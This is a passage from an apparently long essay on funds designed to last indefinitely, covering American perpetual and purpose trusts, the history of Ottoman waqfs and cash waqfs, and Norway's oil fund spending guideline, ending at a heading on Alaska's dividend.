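This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will set up patient funds unprompted. Americans could set up perpetual trusts in three states, but mostly didn't until there was a tax advantage. But founders who wanted a permanent fund for a public purpose could always use a charity, so the low demand may reflect indifference to remote descendants rather than to the long run in general. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach point out that in a typical case the first people to gain from abolishing the rule against perpetuities are the founder's great-great-grandchildren, who share about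 6% of the founder's genes.

The tax advantage may be small. In *How Important Are Perpetual Tax Savings?*, Hines (2013) calculates that in representative cases a perpetual trust saves 9% to 25% of only one component of the cost of such taxes. The savings shrink as investment returns rise. Hines also uses tax returns to argue that perpetual trusts probably account for little of the business in the states that try to attract them.

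Galle, Gamage and Lord (2025) give a very different account in *Taxing Dynasties*. They start from estimates, based on tax returns, that American trusts hold $5.6–7.7 trillion, and infer from gift-tax records that 80–90% of this is permanently exempt from transfer taxes. The exempt wealth comes to $4.5–6.9 trillion, which they put at 3–5.5% of all American wealth. They acknowledge that sparse data forced them to do some guessing. They want a yearly tax on trusts, which they have helped a senator to draft.

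The two findings conflict less than they appear to. A trust counts as "permanently exempt" here if it will never owe the tax, even if it will end in ninety years. The trillions are therefore best read as an upper limit on the wealth in dynasty trusts. Hines's evidence is also more than a decade old, and the exemption has since nearly tripled to $15 million.

It is also unclear how long family trusts can last. If every descendant has two children, the tenth generation has 1,024 members, all with a claim on the fund. Two earlier commentators argued that the growing number of heirs, along with taxes and fees, would deplete dynasty trusts. Galle and colleagues reply that families have always known how to limit the number of heirs, citing the British royal family. They also calculate that a $1 billion trust growing at 6% a year would pass $1 trillion in 120 years. To grow that fast, the trust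 would have to pay out almost nothing, which few families have managed.

### The case against control by the dead

The oldest complaint against perpetuities is that they take property off the market. If a field belongs to one person for life and then to someone who can't yet be identified, nobody can sell it outright. This was a serious problem when most wealth was land. A modern trustee can usually sell any asset and reinvest the proceeds, so the assets can still be traded even though the fund stays in trust. I think this fully answers the complaint for a fund that holds shares and bonds, but not for one whose terms forbid the sale of a particular estate or company.

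Founders' limited foresight is a harder problem. The Victorian reformer Arthur Hobhouse argued that founders can judge well for the people they know but not for those who come long after them. A scholarship for apprentice wheelwrights, for example, was once sensible but would be of little use today. Macey answers that founders know they can't foresee everything and will allow for this in their terms. Some will, but that only helps if they leave someone else the power to decide. Founders who want permanent control are the least likely to do so.

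Courts can also change the terms. Under the long-standing doctrine of cy pres, they can redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one fails. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute from 2000, made private trusts easier to modify too. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff report that Dukeminier and Krier would make modification easier still, because they assume most founders of perpetual trusts mainly want to save tax and wouldn't mind the changes. Tate objects that founders who wanted control would care a great deal about them.

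A court that can rescue a patient fund from an obsolete purpose can probably also approve a higher payout, especially if all the living beneficiaries ask for one. Terms that nobody can change would prevent that, but they would also lock in any mistake the founder made. A partial solution is to make the purpose easy to change and the payout hard to change, since pressure to spend sooner is the more predictable danger.

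Another argument against abolishing the common-law rule against perpetuities is that doing so is unfair to later generations. Every generation of owners would like to decide what happens to its property, but later generations can't if the first owner's decision binds them forever. The rule was a compromise that gave each founder control for about a century. Abolishing it lets today's founders keep control at the expense of future owners, who can't object.

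Finally, people feared the size of the funds. In 1849 a Pennsylvania judge warned that an accumulating trust might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state". Sitkoff treats this as a false alarm, and it was one for the Thellusson and Franklin trusts. But anyone who sets up a patient fund to keep up with owners who reinvest everything wants a milder version of what the judge feared. If the fund succeeds on a large scale, voters and legislators may well react as Parliament did in 1800.

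### Who can enforce the terms

A trust's terms are useful only if somebody can take the trustee to court for breaking them, which is the main reason trust law has traditionally insisted on beneficiaries. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), an English court held that a trust for a non-charitable purpose is generally void because nobody would have a right to enforce it. Lawyers call this the beneficiary principle.

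American states have made many exceptions. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named people, and the first statutes allowed them mainly for the care of pets. These trusts typically had to end after 21 to 25 years, according to King's *The Evolution of Purpose Trusts*, but modern ones can last much longer and serve many other purposes. *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, 2026) adds trusts for cryopreserved remains and, most likely, for the perpetual upkeep of AI companions.

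Crawford argues that the beneficiary principle was a practical way to make sure that someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee, rather than a theory of what trusts are for. Purpose trusts remove that person and leave trustees with more power, so she would put trustees under stricter duties and closer oversight, and limit how long the trusts last and how much wealth they can hold. The stricter duties and oversight would help a perpetual fund, but the limits on duration and size would defeat the point of choosing a purpose trust.

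Having beneficiaries doesn't guarantee that anyone monitors the trustee, either. In a second article, *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries*, Crawford (2026) describes the spread of "silent" trusts, which limit what beneficiaries know, and of arrangements that let a proxy act for them. Both reduce the role of courts. Even well-informed beneficiaries may be poor guardians of a fund meant to last. Although they have good reason to sue a trustee who steals, they have very little reason to sue one who pays them too much, because the losses from an excessive payout fall mostly on people not yet born.

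In the United States, the state attorney general enforces gifts to charity on behalf of society at large and does not have that conflict. Donors generally lose the right to sue once they have given the money, according to the legal review site Jotwell. But the attorney general has many charities to supervise and little to gain from defending a payout rule against a university that wants to spend more.

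A state fund rests on a statute or a constitution, so neither of the old rules limits it. The legislature can let the fund accumulate indefinitely, but it can also repeal the statute. Unless a constitution protects the principal, the fund is about as permanent as its political support.

| Legal form | Permitted life | Power to accumulate income | Who can enforce the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private trust | England: 125 years. US: from about a century to forever, depending on the state | England: the full 125 years. US: usually as long as the state's perpetuities period | Beneficiaries, if they know enough to sue |
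| Charity | Forever | England: generally 21 years for a charitable trust. US: no fixed period, but private foundations have a minimum payout | The attorney general and, in England, the Charity Commission |
| Non-charitable purpose trust | England: generally void, with a few short-lived exceptions. US: from 21 years to forever, depending on the state | Depends on the state | An enforcer whom the founder or a court appoints |
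| State fund | As long as the law behind it stands | Whatever that law allows | Legislators and voters, and courts where the law gives someone a claim |

A founder who wants to benefit people in general, rather than one family or one good cause, has fewer options than the table suggests. A Texan left a will setting up the "James Madison Fund". The trustees were to sell some property and reinvest the income for 346 years, until there was enough for a million-dollar trust fund for every American aged 18 or over. The president, the vice president and the speaker of the House of Representatives were to be permanent trustees. In *Marsh v. Frost National Bank* (2004), a Texas court held that this was not a charitable purpose, so the rule against perpetuities applied and the gift was void. A legislature could set up the same fund, but Sitkoff thinks the private gift would have failed even in a state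 without the rule, because it had no beneficiaries whom a court could identify.

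## Fixing a fund's purpose for ever: the record of the waqf

Islamic law required the founder of a waqf to tie up property for ever, which English judges spent centuries stopping founders from doing. In principle, nobody could change a waqf's purpose afterwards. Muslims founded waqfs for more than a thousand years, and about 20,000 were operating in the Ottoman Empire alone at the end of the eighteenth century. Waqfs are probably the largest trial so far of funds with permanently fixed terms.

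### How a founder made a waqf

In *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, Kuran (2001) dates the waqf's legal form to the decades after about 755. A founder dedicated income-earning property, usually land or buildings, which nobody could then sell, give away or inherit. A deed listed the property, described the purpose and named a manager, the mutawalli, who could be the founder. It usually set out how to choose later managers. The manager collected the rents, ordered repairs, hired staff and paid for the service. A local judge enforced the deed and could dismiss a manager who stole or neglected the work, as Kuran (2013) explains in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*.

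Some waqfs were huge. In 1552 Hurrem, the wife of Sultan Süleyman, founded the Haseki Sultan complex in Jerusalem. Its endowment included 26 villages, 11 flour mills, two soap plants, two bathhouses and a covered bazaar. The income paid for a large soup kitchen, a mosque and two hostels for pilgrims and travellers.

Ottoman founders used staged lawsuits to make their gifts irrevocable. Abu Hanifa, whose school of law the Ottomans followed, had held that founders could take their property back unless a court ruled otherwise, so founders arranged to sue for its return and lose. Cizakca (2010), in *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited*, describes a man in the Anatolian city of Bursa who in 1676 gave a manager 50 grus, a modest sum, to pay for a yearly banquet for the poor. He then demanded the money back, the manager refused, and the judge found for the manager. English landowners had used a staged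 lawsuit for the opposite purpose, to break the fee tail.

### Family waqfs and protection from the sultan

A charitable waqf served the public, while a family waqf mainly served the founder's relatives. The founder of a family waqf could become its first manager on a good salary, employ relatives and pass the job on to a favourite child. Managers of family waqfs normally took 10–15% of the income. Some took whatever was left after other expenses, which gave them a reason to keep charitable spending low.

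Most waqfs served both the founder's family and charity. In the largest study of Ottoman waqfs that Kuran cites, 18% of those registered in the eighteenth century were purely charitable and 7% served only the family. The other 75% were family waqfs that also spent significant sums on outsiders. These percentages are shares of the number of waqfs, not of their wealth, and the sultans' charitable foundations were far bigger than average.

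Kuran argues that many people founded waqfs mainly to protect their wealth. Sultans short of money confiscated private fortunes, especially those of their own officials, but they hesitated to seize a waqf because people considered it sacred and a ruler who took one looked impious. A waqf also usually paid less tax, and it let founders avoid the Qur'anic inheritance rules, which reserve two thirds of an estate for specified relatives. Rulers tolerated this because founders paid for services that the state would otherwise have had to provide. In Kuran's account, founders therefore had to give away part of their wealth to protect the rest.

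The differences between places fit this fairly well. Officials in seventeenth-century Bursa thought their property was safe and founded few family waqfs. In nineteenth-century Egypt, where high officials risked confiscation and execution, family waqfs seem to have multiplied. The evidence covers only a handful of places, and the level of danger in each is a historian's judgement. But the pattern resembles what happened in America, where perpetual trusts became popular once they saved tax. Some people also used waqfs against their creditors. *From Forgiveness to Foreclosure*, a study of debt in Mount Lebanon, opens with a governor who asked the empire's chief mufti in 1875 whether a waqf founded to escape a forced sale was valid.

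Waqf status protected property from rulers, though imperfectly. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six of its rulers tried to seize major waqfs, and judges largely stopped them. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of villages from waqfs in the 1470s, but his son gave them back.

### How much waqfs owned

Nobody has a complete count of waqf property, and the estimates that Kuran collects vary a lot in quality. The highest estimate, that waqfs owned three quarters of landed property in Turkey around 1800, comes from adding up official opinions and reports. Land surveys are better evidence. An Ottoman survey found that waqfs held half of Egypt's land in 1517, and a French survey found that they held half the buildings of Algiers in 1830.

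Historians who sampled Anatolian records statistically put the waqfs' share of tax revenue at 27% in 1530, about the same in the seventeenth century and 16% in the nineteenth, by which time the state was nationalising waqfs. Only about half of the treasury's own taxes came from real estate, so Kuran infers that before the nineteenth century waqfs received at least half of all revenue from land and buildings. In 2001 he had inferred, partly from work by one of these historians, that they controlled about a third of the empire's productive land. Between a third and a half seems a reasonable guess, and I would not rely on the figure of three quarters.

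Waqf money paid for most of the region's medieval mosques and almost all of its soup kitchens. In Istanbul, these kitchens fed as many as 30,000 people a day by the end of the eighteenth century. Waqfs also paid for schools, hospitals, fountains, a lighthouse on the Romanian coast, fruit for local children and the care of storks. Of the Turkish waqfs founded in the eighteenth century, 29% had a strictly religious purpose, and another 25% supported schools that taught religion along with other subjects.

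### Waqfs made of money

Jurists preferred land and buildings because these seemed most likely to last. A cash waqf held money instead. The manager lent it out, usually for a year at a time, and spent the interest on the waqf's purpose, which could be a teacher's salary or an income for the founder, according to Jon Mandaville's *Usurious Piety* (1979). By the sixteenth century, according to Kuran, more than half of all new Ottoman waqfs were cash waqfs, though most were small.

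Cash waqfs raised two legal problems, since money can be lost and Islamic law forbids interest. Karataş (2010), in *The Cash Waqfs Debate of 1545-1548*, describes how Çivizade, the senior judge for the European provinces, attacked the practice. Çivizade pointed out that only one of the Hanafi school's early authorities, Zufar, had clearly allowed endowments of money, and that most scholars thought him a weak authority. He also warned that managers who ignored the rules on lending would be practising usury. Sultan Süleyman agreed and banned new cash waqfs.

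The new chief mufti, Ebussuud, answered with a ruling and then a 28-page treatise. He admitted that the books seemed to be against him, but he argued from custom and the common good. People throughout the Ottoman heartland endowed cash, judges had long approved it, and most mosques and welfare institutions there depended on it. A sheikh from Sofia, Bali Baba, also wrote furious letters defending the practice, arguing that Çivizade did not understand how Islam had taken root in the Balkans. Çivizade died in 1547, and in 1548 the sultan lifted the ban, changing the rules on what could be a waqf for the second time in about three years. In his decree he said that mosques had fallen into ruin under the ban and that most donors had no land to give. Karataş thinks personal grudges mattered too, since Çivizade had been chief mufti until the sultan dismissed him.

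In economic terms the loans bore interest, although Ottoman courts did not class it as such. In one common arrangement, the borrower transferred a house to the waqf as security, went on living there and paid rent until the loan was repaid. Some modern jurists say that the payments on such loans were a share of the borrower's profits. Cizakca reasoned that profit shares would rise and fall with business, but of the 1,563 waqf accounts he checked from Bursa, all but four showed steady returns of between 9% and 12%. Islahi, in *Cash waqf*, objects that Mandaville's title makes the institution sound like usury in disguise. Cizakca's figures show what borrowers paid, so they can't settle that objection, which concerns what the law prohibited.

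### How long they lasted and whether they grew

Cizakca tested the predictions that both sides made in the 1540s about whether cash waqfs would survive. He traced 761 of them through Bursa's registers at intervals of roughly twenty years from 1555 to 1823. Of these, 148 (19%) lasted more than a century. If the risk of loss was constant, it was about 1.6% a year.

The figure could be too low or too high. Cizakca considers it a minimum, because clerks often left out the district he needed to identify a waqf. The registers also stop in 1823, so they could not show that a waqf founded after 1723 lasted a century. But a waqf that failed within a few years might never have appeared in the registers he sampled. He knew of no similar count for property waqfs, so it is still unclear whether land outlasted money. Property waqfs also faced problems, including fires, earthquakes, exhausted soil and tenants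 who refused to pay more.

Cizakca then looked at 36 of the waqfs that had lasted a century. In 29 of them, managers had added to the original capital from unspent income or gifts by other waqfs. He concludes that these additions helped them survive. They may have, but he does not compare the survivors with the waqfs that failed, and a waqf that lasts a century has more time to receive gifts. The count also does not show whether the capital kept up with prices.

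The 1785 accounts of a waqf that helped a Bursa neighbourhood pay its taxes show capital of 2,729 grus, up from an original 2,377.5. The waqf lent the money to twenty people and earned 257.5 grus, or 9.4%. The manager spent 86.5 on taxes, prayers, candles and wages, and added the remaining 171 to the capital. The waqf paid out about 3% and grew by about 6% before inflation, which would be respectable for a modern endowment. A waqf whose deed assigned all of its income to a purpose could at best maintain its capital.

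Founders also held returns down by fixing the interest rate. Bursa's waqfs earned about 11% in the late seventeenth century, while French merchants reported market rates of 18–25% in Istanbul. Leaving aside defaults, a fund that earns 11% falls behind one that earns 20% by about 7.5% a year before any spending. Cizakca suspects that managers borrowed cheaply from their own waqfs and lent the money to bankers at a profit. He shows that managers borrowed more often after 1749, when the registers began to record borrowers' names. But the latest Istanbul rate he gives, for 1748, is only 10%, so the profit may have disappeared by then. His suspicion is more plausible for the seventeenth century, but the registers from that period don't record who borrowed.

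### The cost of terms nobody could change

Kuran thinks the fixed interest rates were one case of a general fault, which he calls "static perpetuity". The deed fixed a waqf's purpose and means for ever, and the manager had to carry it out. He imagines a waqf that supports an inn on a trade route. Two centuries later, merchants use another road, but the manager can't spend the money on a port or even a different inn. Jurists had foreseen this problem and made the poor the fallback beneficiary of every waqf. That kept the money in use, but Kuran suggests it may eventually have produced more poor relief than was useful.

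The inn is hypothetical, as is Kuran's farm whose founder required it to grow cabbages for ever, and his real examples are less dramatic. In 1789 some employees of the Haseki Sultan complex wanted a money changer to help with its growing finances. The manager decided against it because the 237-year-old deed did not provide for the post. Ottoman deeds often included a standard list of permitted changes, but managers could use it only once unless the founder said otherwise. Waqfs also couldn't pool their money unless their founders had allowed it, which mattered more as technology changed. Small waqfs that could each keep a public fountain running could not separately pipe water to every house in a city. From the 1850s Middle Eastern cities set up municipalities modelled on European ones to do such work.

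Founders had good reasons for strict terms. They feared that managers would steal, and their economies changed so slowly that rigid terms must have seemed to do little harm. Anyone who wants to stop future trustees from spending the principal is making much the same bet today, but in an economy that changes far faster.

Kuran also argues that the waqf helped hold back the region's whole economy and, in his 2013 paper, its democracy. These claims are much harder to test, because Europe and the Middle East differed in many ways, and Kuran himself describes the difference in how they handled perpetual gifts as one of degree.

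### How flexible were they really?

Kuran reports that other historians think managers had more freedom than the rules suggest. Miriam Hoexter studied an Algerian waqf for the benefit of Mecca and Medina, whose managers used their authority to buy, sell and exchange property to enlarge the endowment between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Ronald Jennings found that some founders in sixteenth-century Trabzon, on the Black Sea, told managers to use their own judgement in business, and that courts tolerated a wide range of changes. Haim Gerber cites a Palestinian jurist who had to decide what to do with the endowment of a mosque whose congregation had moved away. The jurist found room for individual interpretation, which in practice let the money go to another mosque.

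Managers also found ways around the limits on leases. Classical law allowed a waqf to let buildings for one year at a time and land for three, so tenants had little reason to maintain them. After fires destroyed many waqf buildings in Istanbul, a law of 1611–12 endorsed a "double rent". The tenant paid a lump sum roughly equal to the property's value, which funded rebuilding, and then a yearly rent of about 1% to 3% of that sum. These leases could run for up to ninety years. They saved buildings that the waqf could not afford to repair, but tenants gradually came to treat the property as their own, and by the nineteenth century they could leave it to their relatives.

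Kuran replies that a loophole is a poor substitute for permission. Managers who used one risked a lawsuit, and court records can't show the changes they were afraid to try. Loopholes also made theft easier. A manager could swap a waqf's good farm for an uncle's bad one and bribe a judge to approve it. I find this convincing for the lenient courts that Gerber and Jennings describe, but less so for the Algerian waqf, whose managers could change its investments without a loophole. That waqf was also perpetual, so the default rules, rather than perpetuity itself, caused much of the harm Kuran describes.

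Loose wording also did damage. Hurrem's deed said that her waqf was for the poor and needy, but also for righteous believers living near the holy places. Almost any Muslim in Jerusalem could claim to be one. By the eighteenth century, some of the city's richest families and an Ottoman governor were drawing an income from the waqf.

### When the state took over

Rulers kept looking to waqfs for revenue. *Shariʿa and Governance in Ottoman Egypt* (Atçıl and Markiewicz, 2024) describes a disputed attempt to tax Egypt's endowments in the mid-sixteenth century. Ebussuud, the leading defender of cash waqfs, supported the attempt. Kuran argues that by the nineteenth century, corruption and inefficiency had eroded much of the public respect that had protected waqfs. The decisive change came when Sultan Mahmud II placed nearly all of them under a ministry, which collected their income and returned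 part of it as "aid". According to Cizakca, later governments cut these payments to a quarter of their original level. In 1954 the Turkish state pooled what remained of the old cash waqfs to create a bank. Cizakca blames their end mainly on state policy.

Today's waqfs share little with the old ones except the name. *The Islamic Waqf's Long Civic Shadow* (Kuran, 2023) describes the modern waqf as essentially a self-governing charitable corporation. Its board can replace a farm with shares, cut staff to pay for repairs, or change the services and even the goals. This removes most of the old rigidity, but it also gives later trustees much of the freedom that a patient founder would want to deny them.

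### What a designer should copy and avoid

The staged lawsuit is worth copying where courts will allow it, because it tests the terms while the founder is still alive to correct them. Founders could also copy Bursa's more successful cash waqfs, which spent part of their income and added the rest to the capital. In Bursa this seems to have depended on income happening to exceed expenses, so a founder who wants it to continue should write it into the deed. Naming a fallback beneficiary takes little effort and gives the fund somewhere to send its income if the original purpose dies out.

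The deed should protect the value of the principal and leave the manager free to change what the fund owns. It should not fix an interest rate or any other number that will become outdated. If the deed must set a rate, a formula tied to current returns is safer. Managers should not be able to borrow from the fund or keep whatever the charity doesn't spend. The purpose needs to be narrow enough to exclude the governor, but someone other than the manager should be able to revise it more than once.

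What protected waqfs from rulers for so long is harder to copy. Part of it was their sacredness, which a lawyer cannot write into a deed. But waqfs also had many beneficiaries who would resist a seizure, and a founder can create those by paying many people a little every year. The drawback is that these people will defend the payout as firmly as the principal. Officials in Istanbul repeatedly tried to trim the list of people living off the Haseki Sultan waqf, and each time its managers went back to adding names.

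## Setting the payout of a state fund: Norway and Alaska

The manager of a waqf had to follow a deed that a judge could enforce. But in a state fund, the legislature that sets the payout also spends the money, and it can usually change the terms by an ordinary vote. Norway and Alaska both faced this problem when they began to save their oil revenue. Alaskans protected the principal in their constitution but left the payout to politicians. Norwegians left both to politicians, who adopted a guideline that the main parties have accepted for 25 years.

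### How oil money reaches the Norwegian budget

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, received its first deposit, just under 2 billion kroner, in May 1996. By August 2026 it was worth 22.7 trillion kroner, or more than $2 trillion, according to IPE (2026), a magazine for pension investors.

Deposits into Norway's fund come from petroleum taxes and the state's own stakes in oil and gas. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, part of the budget proposal, put this revenue at 557 billion kroner for the year. After 36 billion in costs, 521 billion would go into the fund. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money abroad under a mandate from the ministry, with about 70% in shares. Investing abroad keeps the oil money from driving up wages and prices at home.

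The Norwegian state spends far more than it collects in taxes outside the petroleum industry. Each year the Storting, Norway's parliament, covers this "non-oil deficit" with a transfer from the fund. The ministry estimated the 2026 transfer at 452 billion kroner, which would leave the fund with 69 billion of that year's oil money and everything its investments earned.

Investment returns now affect the fund's size much more than oil does. In its 2026 white paper, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance reported a return of 15.1% for 2025, measured in the mix of currencies the fund holds. That came to about 2,362 billion kroner, while oil money added 327 billion after the transfer to the budget. A stronger krone reduced the fund's value in kroner by 1,155 billion, but did not reduce what it could buy abroad. The fund ended the year at 21,268 billion kroner.

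### The guideline of 2001

In 2001 Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg's government proposed that Norway should over time spend only the fund's expected real return, to preserve the fund's purchasing power for later generations. The government put the expected return at 4%, and a later government lowered it to 3% from the 2018 budget. Spending was already close to 3% by then, so the change removed room for future increases without forcing cuts.

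The guideline applies to the structural deficit, which is the non-oil deficit adjusted to remove the effects of booms, recessions and other temporary swings. If a recession costs the government 50 billion kroner in lost taxes and extra unemployment benefits, the transfer from the fund rises by 50 billion but the structural deficit stays the same, so nobody has to vote for an exception.

The two measures can differ widely. For 2026 the ministry proposed a structural deficit of 579 billion kroner, 127 billion (28%) more than the transfer it expected. Most of the gap came from a change in how employers pass on income tax, which brought extra payments into the early part of the year. Newspapers tend to report the structural deficit as the amount withdrawn.

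The structural figure also changes during the year. The Storting raised it to 584 billion kroner when it adopted the budget, and the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) brought it back to 579 billion in May. By October the estimate was 583.4 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Plans to Spend $63.6 Billion from Wealth Fund in 2027* (2026). The government has proposed 608.4 billion for 2027. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) puts that at 2.7% of the fund and, after adjusting for prices, only 4.9 billion more than in 2026.

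Governments may spend more than 3% in a serious downturn, and if the fund loses value they should adjust spending gradually over several years. To leave room for this, the ministry wants spending to stay below 3% in normal years, and estimates that a normal rate of 2.7% would average out at 3% over time. In *Norway Selected Issues*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Vargas (2025) gives three reasons for this margin: crises happen, spending is hard to cut during them, and governments are slow to withdraw emergency measures afterwards.

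Norway used this flexibility during the pandemic. In May 2020 the government raised planned spending for the year from 243.6 billion kroner to 419.6 billion, or from 2.6% of the fund to 4.2%, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway to Double Oil Money Spending and Expects Economic Slow Down* (2020). The government expected only about 98 billion kroner of petroleum income that year. The finance minister, Jan Tore Sanner, warned that the increase would mean spending less in later years.

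By 2024 the rate was back at 2.6%, mainly because the fund had grown so much. Norway's spending had not returned to its old level, and the structural deficit that year was 410 billion kroner, almost as much (before adjusting for inflation) as the emergency plan of 2020.

### A steady percentage of a growing fund

The ministry's figures for three recent years show how much spending can rise while the rate hardly moves.

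| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural deficit, billion kroner at 2026 prices | 438 | 551 | 579 |
| As a share of the fund | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| As a share of the mainland economy | 10.2% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| As a share of government spending | 21.5% | 25.8% | 26.8% |

The mainland economy is everything except offshore petroleum and international shipping. Spending from the fund rose by about a third after inflation in two years, partly because of military and civilian support for Ukraine, but it stayed within the guideline.

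The 2025 budget shows how this happens. The Norwegian government's record lists a structural deficit of 492 billion kroner when the Storting adopted the budget and 542 billion by the middle of the year, both equal to 2.7% of the fund. The first figure implies a forecast that the fund would start the year with about 18,200 billion kroner, but it started with about 19,700 billion. The higher starting value allowed an extra 50 billion of spending at the same rate, so nobody had to break the guideline or argue for loosening it.

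Two former finance ministers from opposite ends of Norwegian politics criticised this habit in August 2026. According to Digi.no's *Tangen*, Siv Jensen of the right-wing Progress Party said that politicians now call almost everything a crisis measure and never say how they will pay for it. She said the fund supplied one krone in ten of the budget in her time, compared with about one in four now. Kristin Halvorsen of the Socialist Left agreed, and complained that governments now throw billions at high electricity and fuel prices without studying the problem first. Both were criticising spending that the guideline allows, so stricter compliance would not satisfy them.

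Vargas tested how Norwegian budgets respond to output and to the fund's value, using 23 yearly observations. When output is 1% further above the economy's normal capacity, the government tightens its structural balance by about 0.45% of GDP, which helps to steady the economy. But when the fund's value exceeds its trend by 10% of GDP, the structural balance worsens by about 0.24% of GDP. That is roughly what one would expect if the government spent a little under 3% of the fund's value. It seems to show that governments have followed the guideline, and that following it ties the Norwegian budget to world share prices.

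Vargas would add a ceiling that lets spending grow only as fast as the mainland economy's potential. The guideline would still set the long-run level of spending, but gains from a good year on the stock market would no longer pay for new programmes. Blöchliger (2026), writing for the OECD, recommends a medium-term spending plan alongside the guideline.

Such a ceiling would work only if it started low enough. If the real return is 3% and the mainland economy grows 1.5% a year, as Vargas assumes, a payout that starts at 579 billion kroner and grows with the economy has a present value of about 38,600 billion. The fund started 2026 with 21,268 billion. Petroleum still in the ground would add perhaps 4,300 billion, since Stoltenberg, in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Annual white paper on the Government Pension Fund* (2026), said that Norway's financial wealth is roughly five times the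 value of that petroleum. Even with this addition, the money would run out in about 75 years. Vargas's own simulations mostly look safer because they stop in 2050 and start from the lower deficit of 2024. Vargas also suggests that the government recalibrate the ceiling from time to time, which could reduce the payout before the money ran out.

The guideline avoids this danger, but it will become harder to follow. If Norway keeps spending 2.7% of a fund that earns 3%, and no new oil money arrives, the payout will fall from 13% of the mainland economy to under 9% by 2060. Meanwhile, an ageing population is pushing spending up. Vargas cites a government projection that the gap between spending and revenue will widen by about 6% of GDP over the same period. Future governments would need very large tax rises or service cuts to stay within a rule that has so far mostly let them spend more.

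### What a crash would do

In *The Finance Speech* (2026), Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund at Norges Bank, said it was "fairly likely" that the fund could disappear. He imagined a repeat of the crash that began in 1929, with shares losing 80% of their value. The fund would lose more than 12,000 billion kroner, leaving less than 10,000 billion. Spending 3% of that would provide about 290 billion a year instead of 579 billion. Tangen compared the difference to the defence budget plus the cost of running every Norwegian hospital.

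His comparison slightly understates the cut, since 579 billion is 2.7% of the fund, not 3%. At 2.7%, the smaller fund would provide only about 260 billion. But Tangen pointed out that a fund of 10,000 billion would only be back to its 2019 size. Even the smaller payout would exceed the 243.6 billion the government had planned to spend in 2020 before the pandemic, though not after adjusting for inflation. A crash would do so much harm because Norway has used the gains since then to fund permanent services.

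Under the guideline, governments should make such cuts gradually, which is sensible if markets recover in a year or two. Tangen was more worried about a lost decade, when tax revenue might also fall and the cost of benefits rise. If Norway kept spending 579 billion a year from a fund of 9,700 billion, it would pay out about 6% in the first year. At a real return of 3%, the fund would be empty in about 24 years.

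An 80% fall in shares is an extreme case, and Tangen thought a full depression less likely now that central banks can lend in emergencies and governments guarantee deposits. In a milder case, where the world splits into rival trading blocs, Norges Bank's own stress test estimated a loss of 37%, or 7.7 trillion kroner, according to *NBIM quantifies the portfolio threat of economic fragmentation*. The guideline would eventually require cuts of more than a third in that case too. Smaller swings are routine. The fund lost 1,270 billion kroner in the first quarter of 2026, more than two years of payouts, and had regained all of it by August.

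Tangen's case that the fund is "fairly likely" to disappear is weaker than the arithmetic. He argued that no country has ever held on to a great financial fortune, and gave Spain, Britain and Argentina as examples. None of the three had a fund with a payout rule, so they are little evidence of how long such a rule can last. They are better evidence that war can use up a country's wealth. Britain sold much of its foreign wealth to pay for the First World War and lost most of the rest after the Second began, and a modern government in that position would probably do the same.

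The government says Norway has already planned for falls in the fund's value. In its 2026 white paper, it points to the margin below 3% and argues that a fund with no large debts to repay can wait for markets to recover. *Frykter ikke boblesprekk* (Nag and Gjerde, 2026) reports that when journalists asked Stoltenberg in June about a possible bubble in AI shares, he replied that the fund must take part in both the rises and the falls. This is a good answer for the fund, which can hold on to its shares through a crash, but it is less convincing for the budget, because hospitals need paying every month. In its budget proposal, the ministry admits that Norway is more vulnerable than before to a lasting fall in the fund's value.

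### What holds the guideline in place

The guideline comes from a white paper and has no constitutional force. The Storting decides each year how much to transfer. The white paper for 2026 credits the fund's success to "broad support" across successive governments and parliaments, but a majority that wanted to spend 5% next year would only need to pass a budget.

The present Labour government has no majority, so it must negotiate each budget with four centrist and left-wing parties. This gives small parties a chance to use the fund for other purposes. In the 2026 budget talks, the Socialist Left tried and failed to make the fund sell its Israeli investments, according to The Local's *Cheaper transport and dental care* (2025). The party instead won a billion kroner of aid for Gaza, which came from the budget and did not change the fund's investments.

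Norway's first attempt at a state fund suggests that stronger legal protection might not have helped much. The State Reserve Fund of 1904 was written into the constitution and could be used only for national emergencies. Its managers bought British, French and German government bonds, which seemed very safe. The First World War followed, and the fund's value fell sharply without any raid by parliament. What Tangen quotes as "unrealistic accounting" kept the fund going on paper until Norway wound it up in 1925.

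The terms of today's fund can change quickly. Since 2004 an independent Council on Ethics had advised which companies the fund should exclude for their products or conduct. In 2025 the fund drew heavy criticism for owning shares in Israeli companies involved in the war in Gaza, and it sold some of those shares. On 23 October Stoltenberg told the Storting that the ethical guidelines needed a review. The Storting asked for one on 4 November, and three days later the ministry appointed a commission and replaced the guidelines with temporary ones. The council now passes the names of problem companies to Norges Bank, which can press them to improve, but the council no longer recommends that the fund sell their shares.

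The commission reported in October 2026 and proposed letting the fund invest in some companies that make nuclear weapons. Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons but can't own shares in the companies that make them. A Greens politician called the idea "completely crazy", and the Socialist Left's leader said that pausing the council had been a mistake (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). Labour needs both parties to pass its budget. The Progress Party welcomed the proposal, arguing that the fund exists to pay for the welfare of Norwegians' children and grandchildren and should not be a tool of foreign policy. The Storting has yet to decide.

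The change didn't alter the payout, and an elected parliament asked for it openly, but the new rules came only 15 days after the minister's speech. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, asks whether a welfare state that has come to depend on the fund's returns can still afford strict ethics. If it can't, a large payout may help the fund grow, because voters who live off the returns have a reason to oppose anything that reduces them, though they also have a reason to want the returns spent.

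### Alaska's dividend

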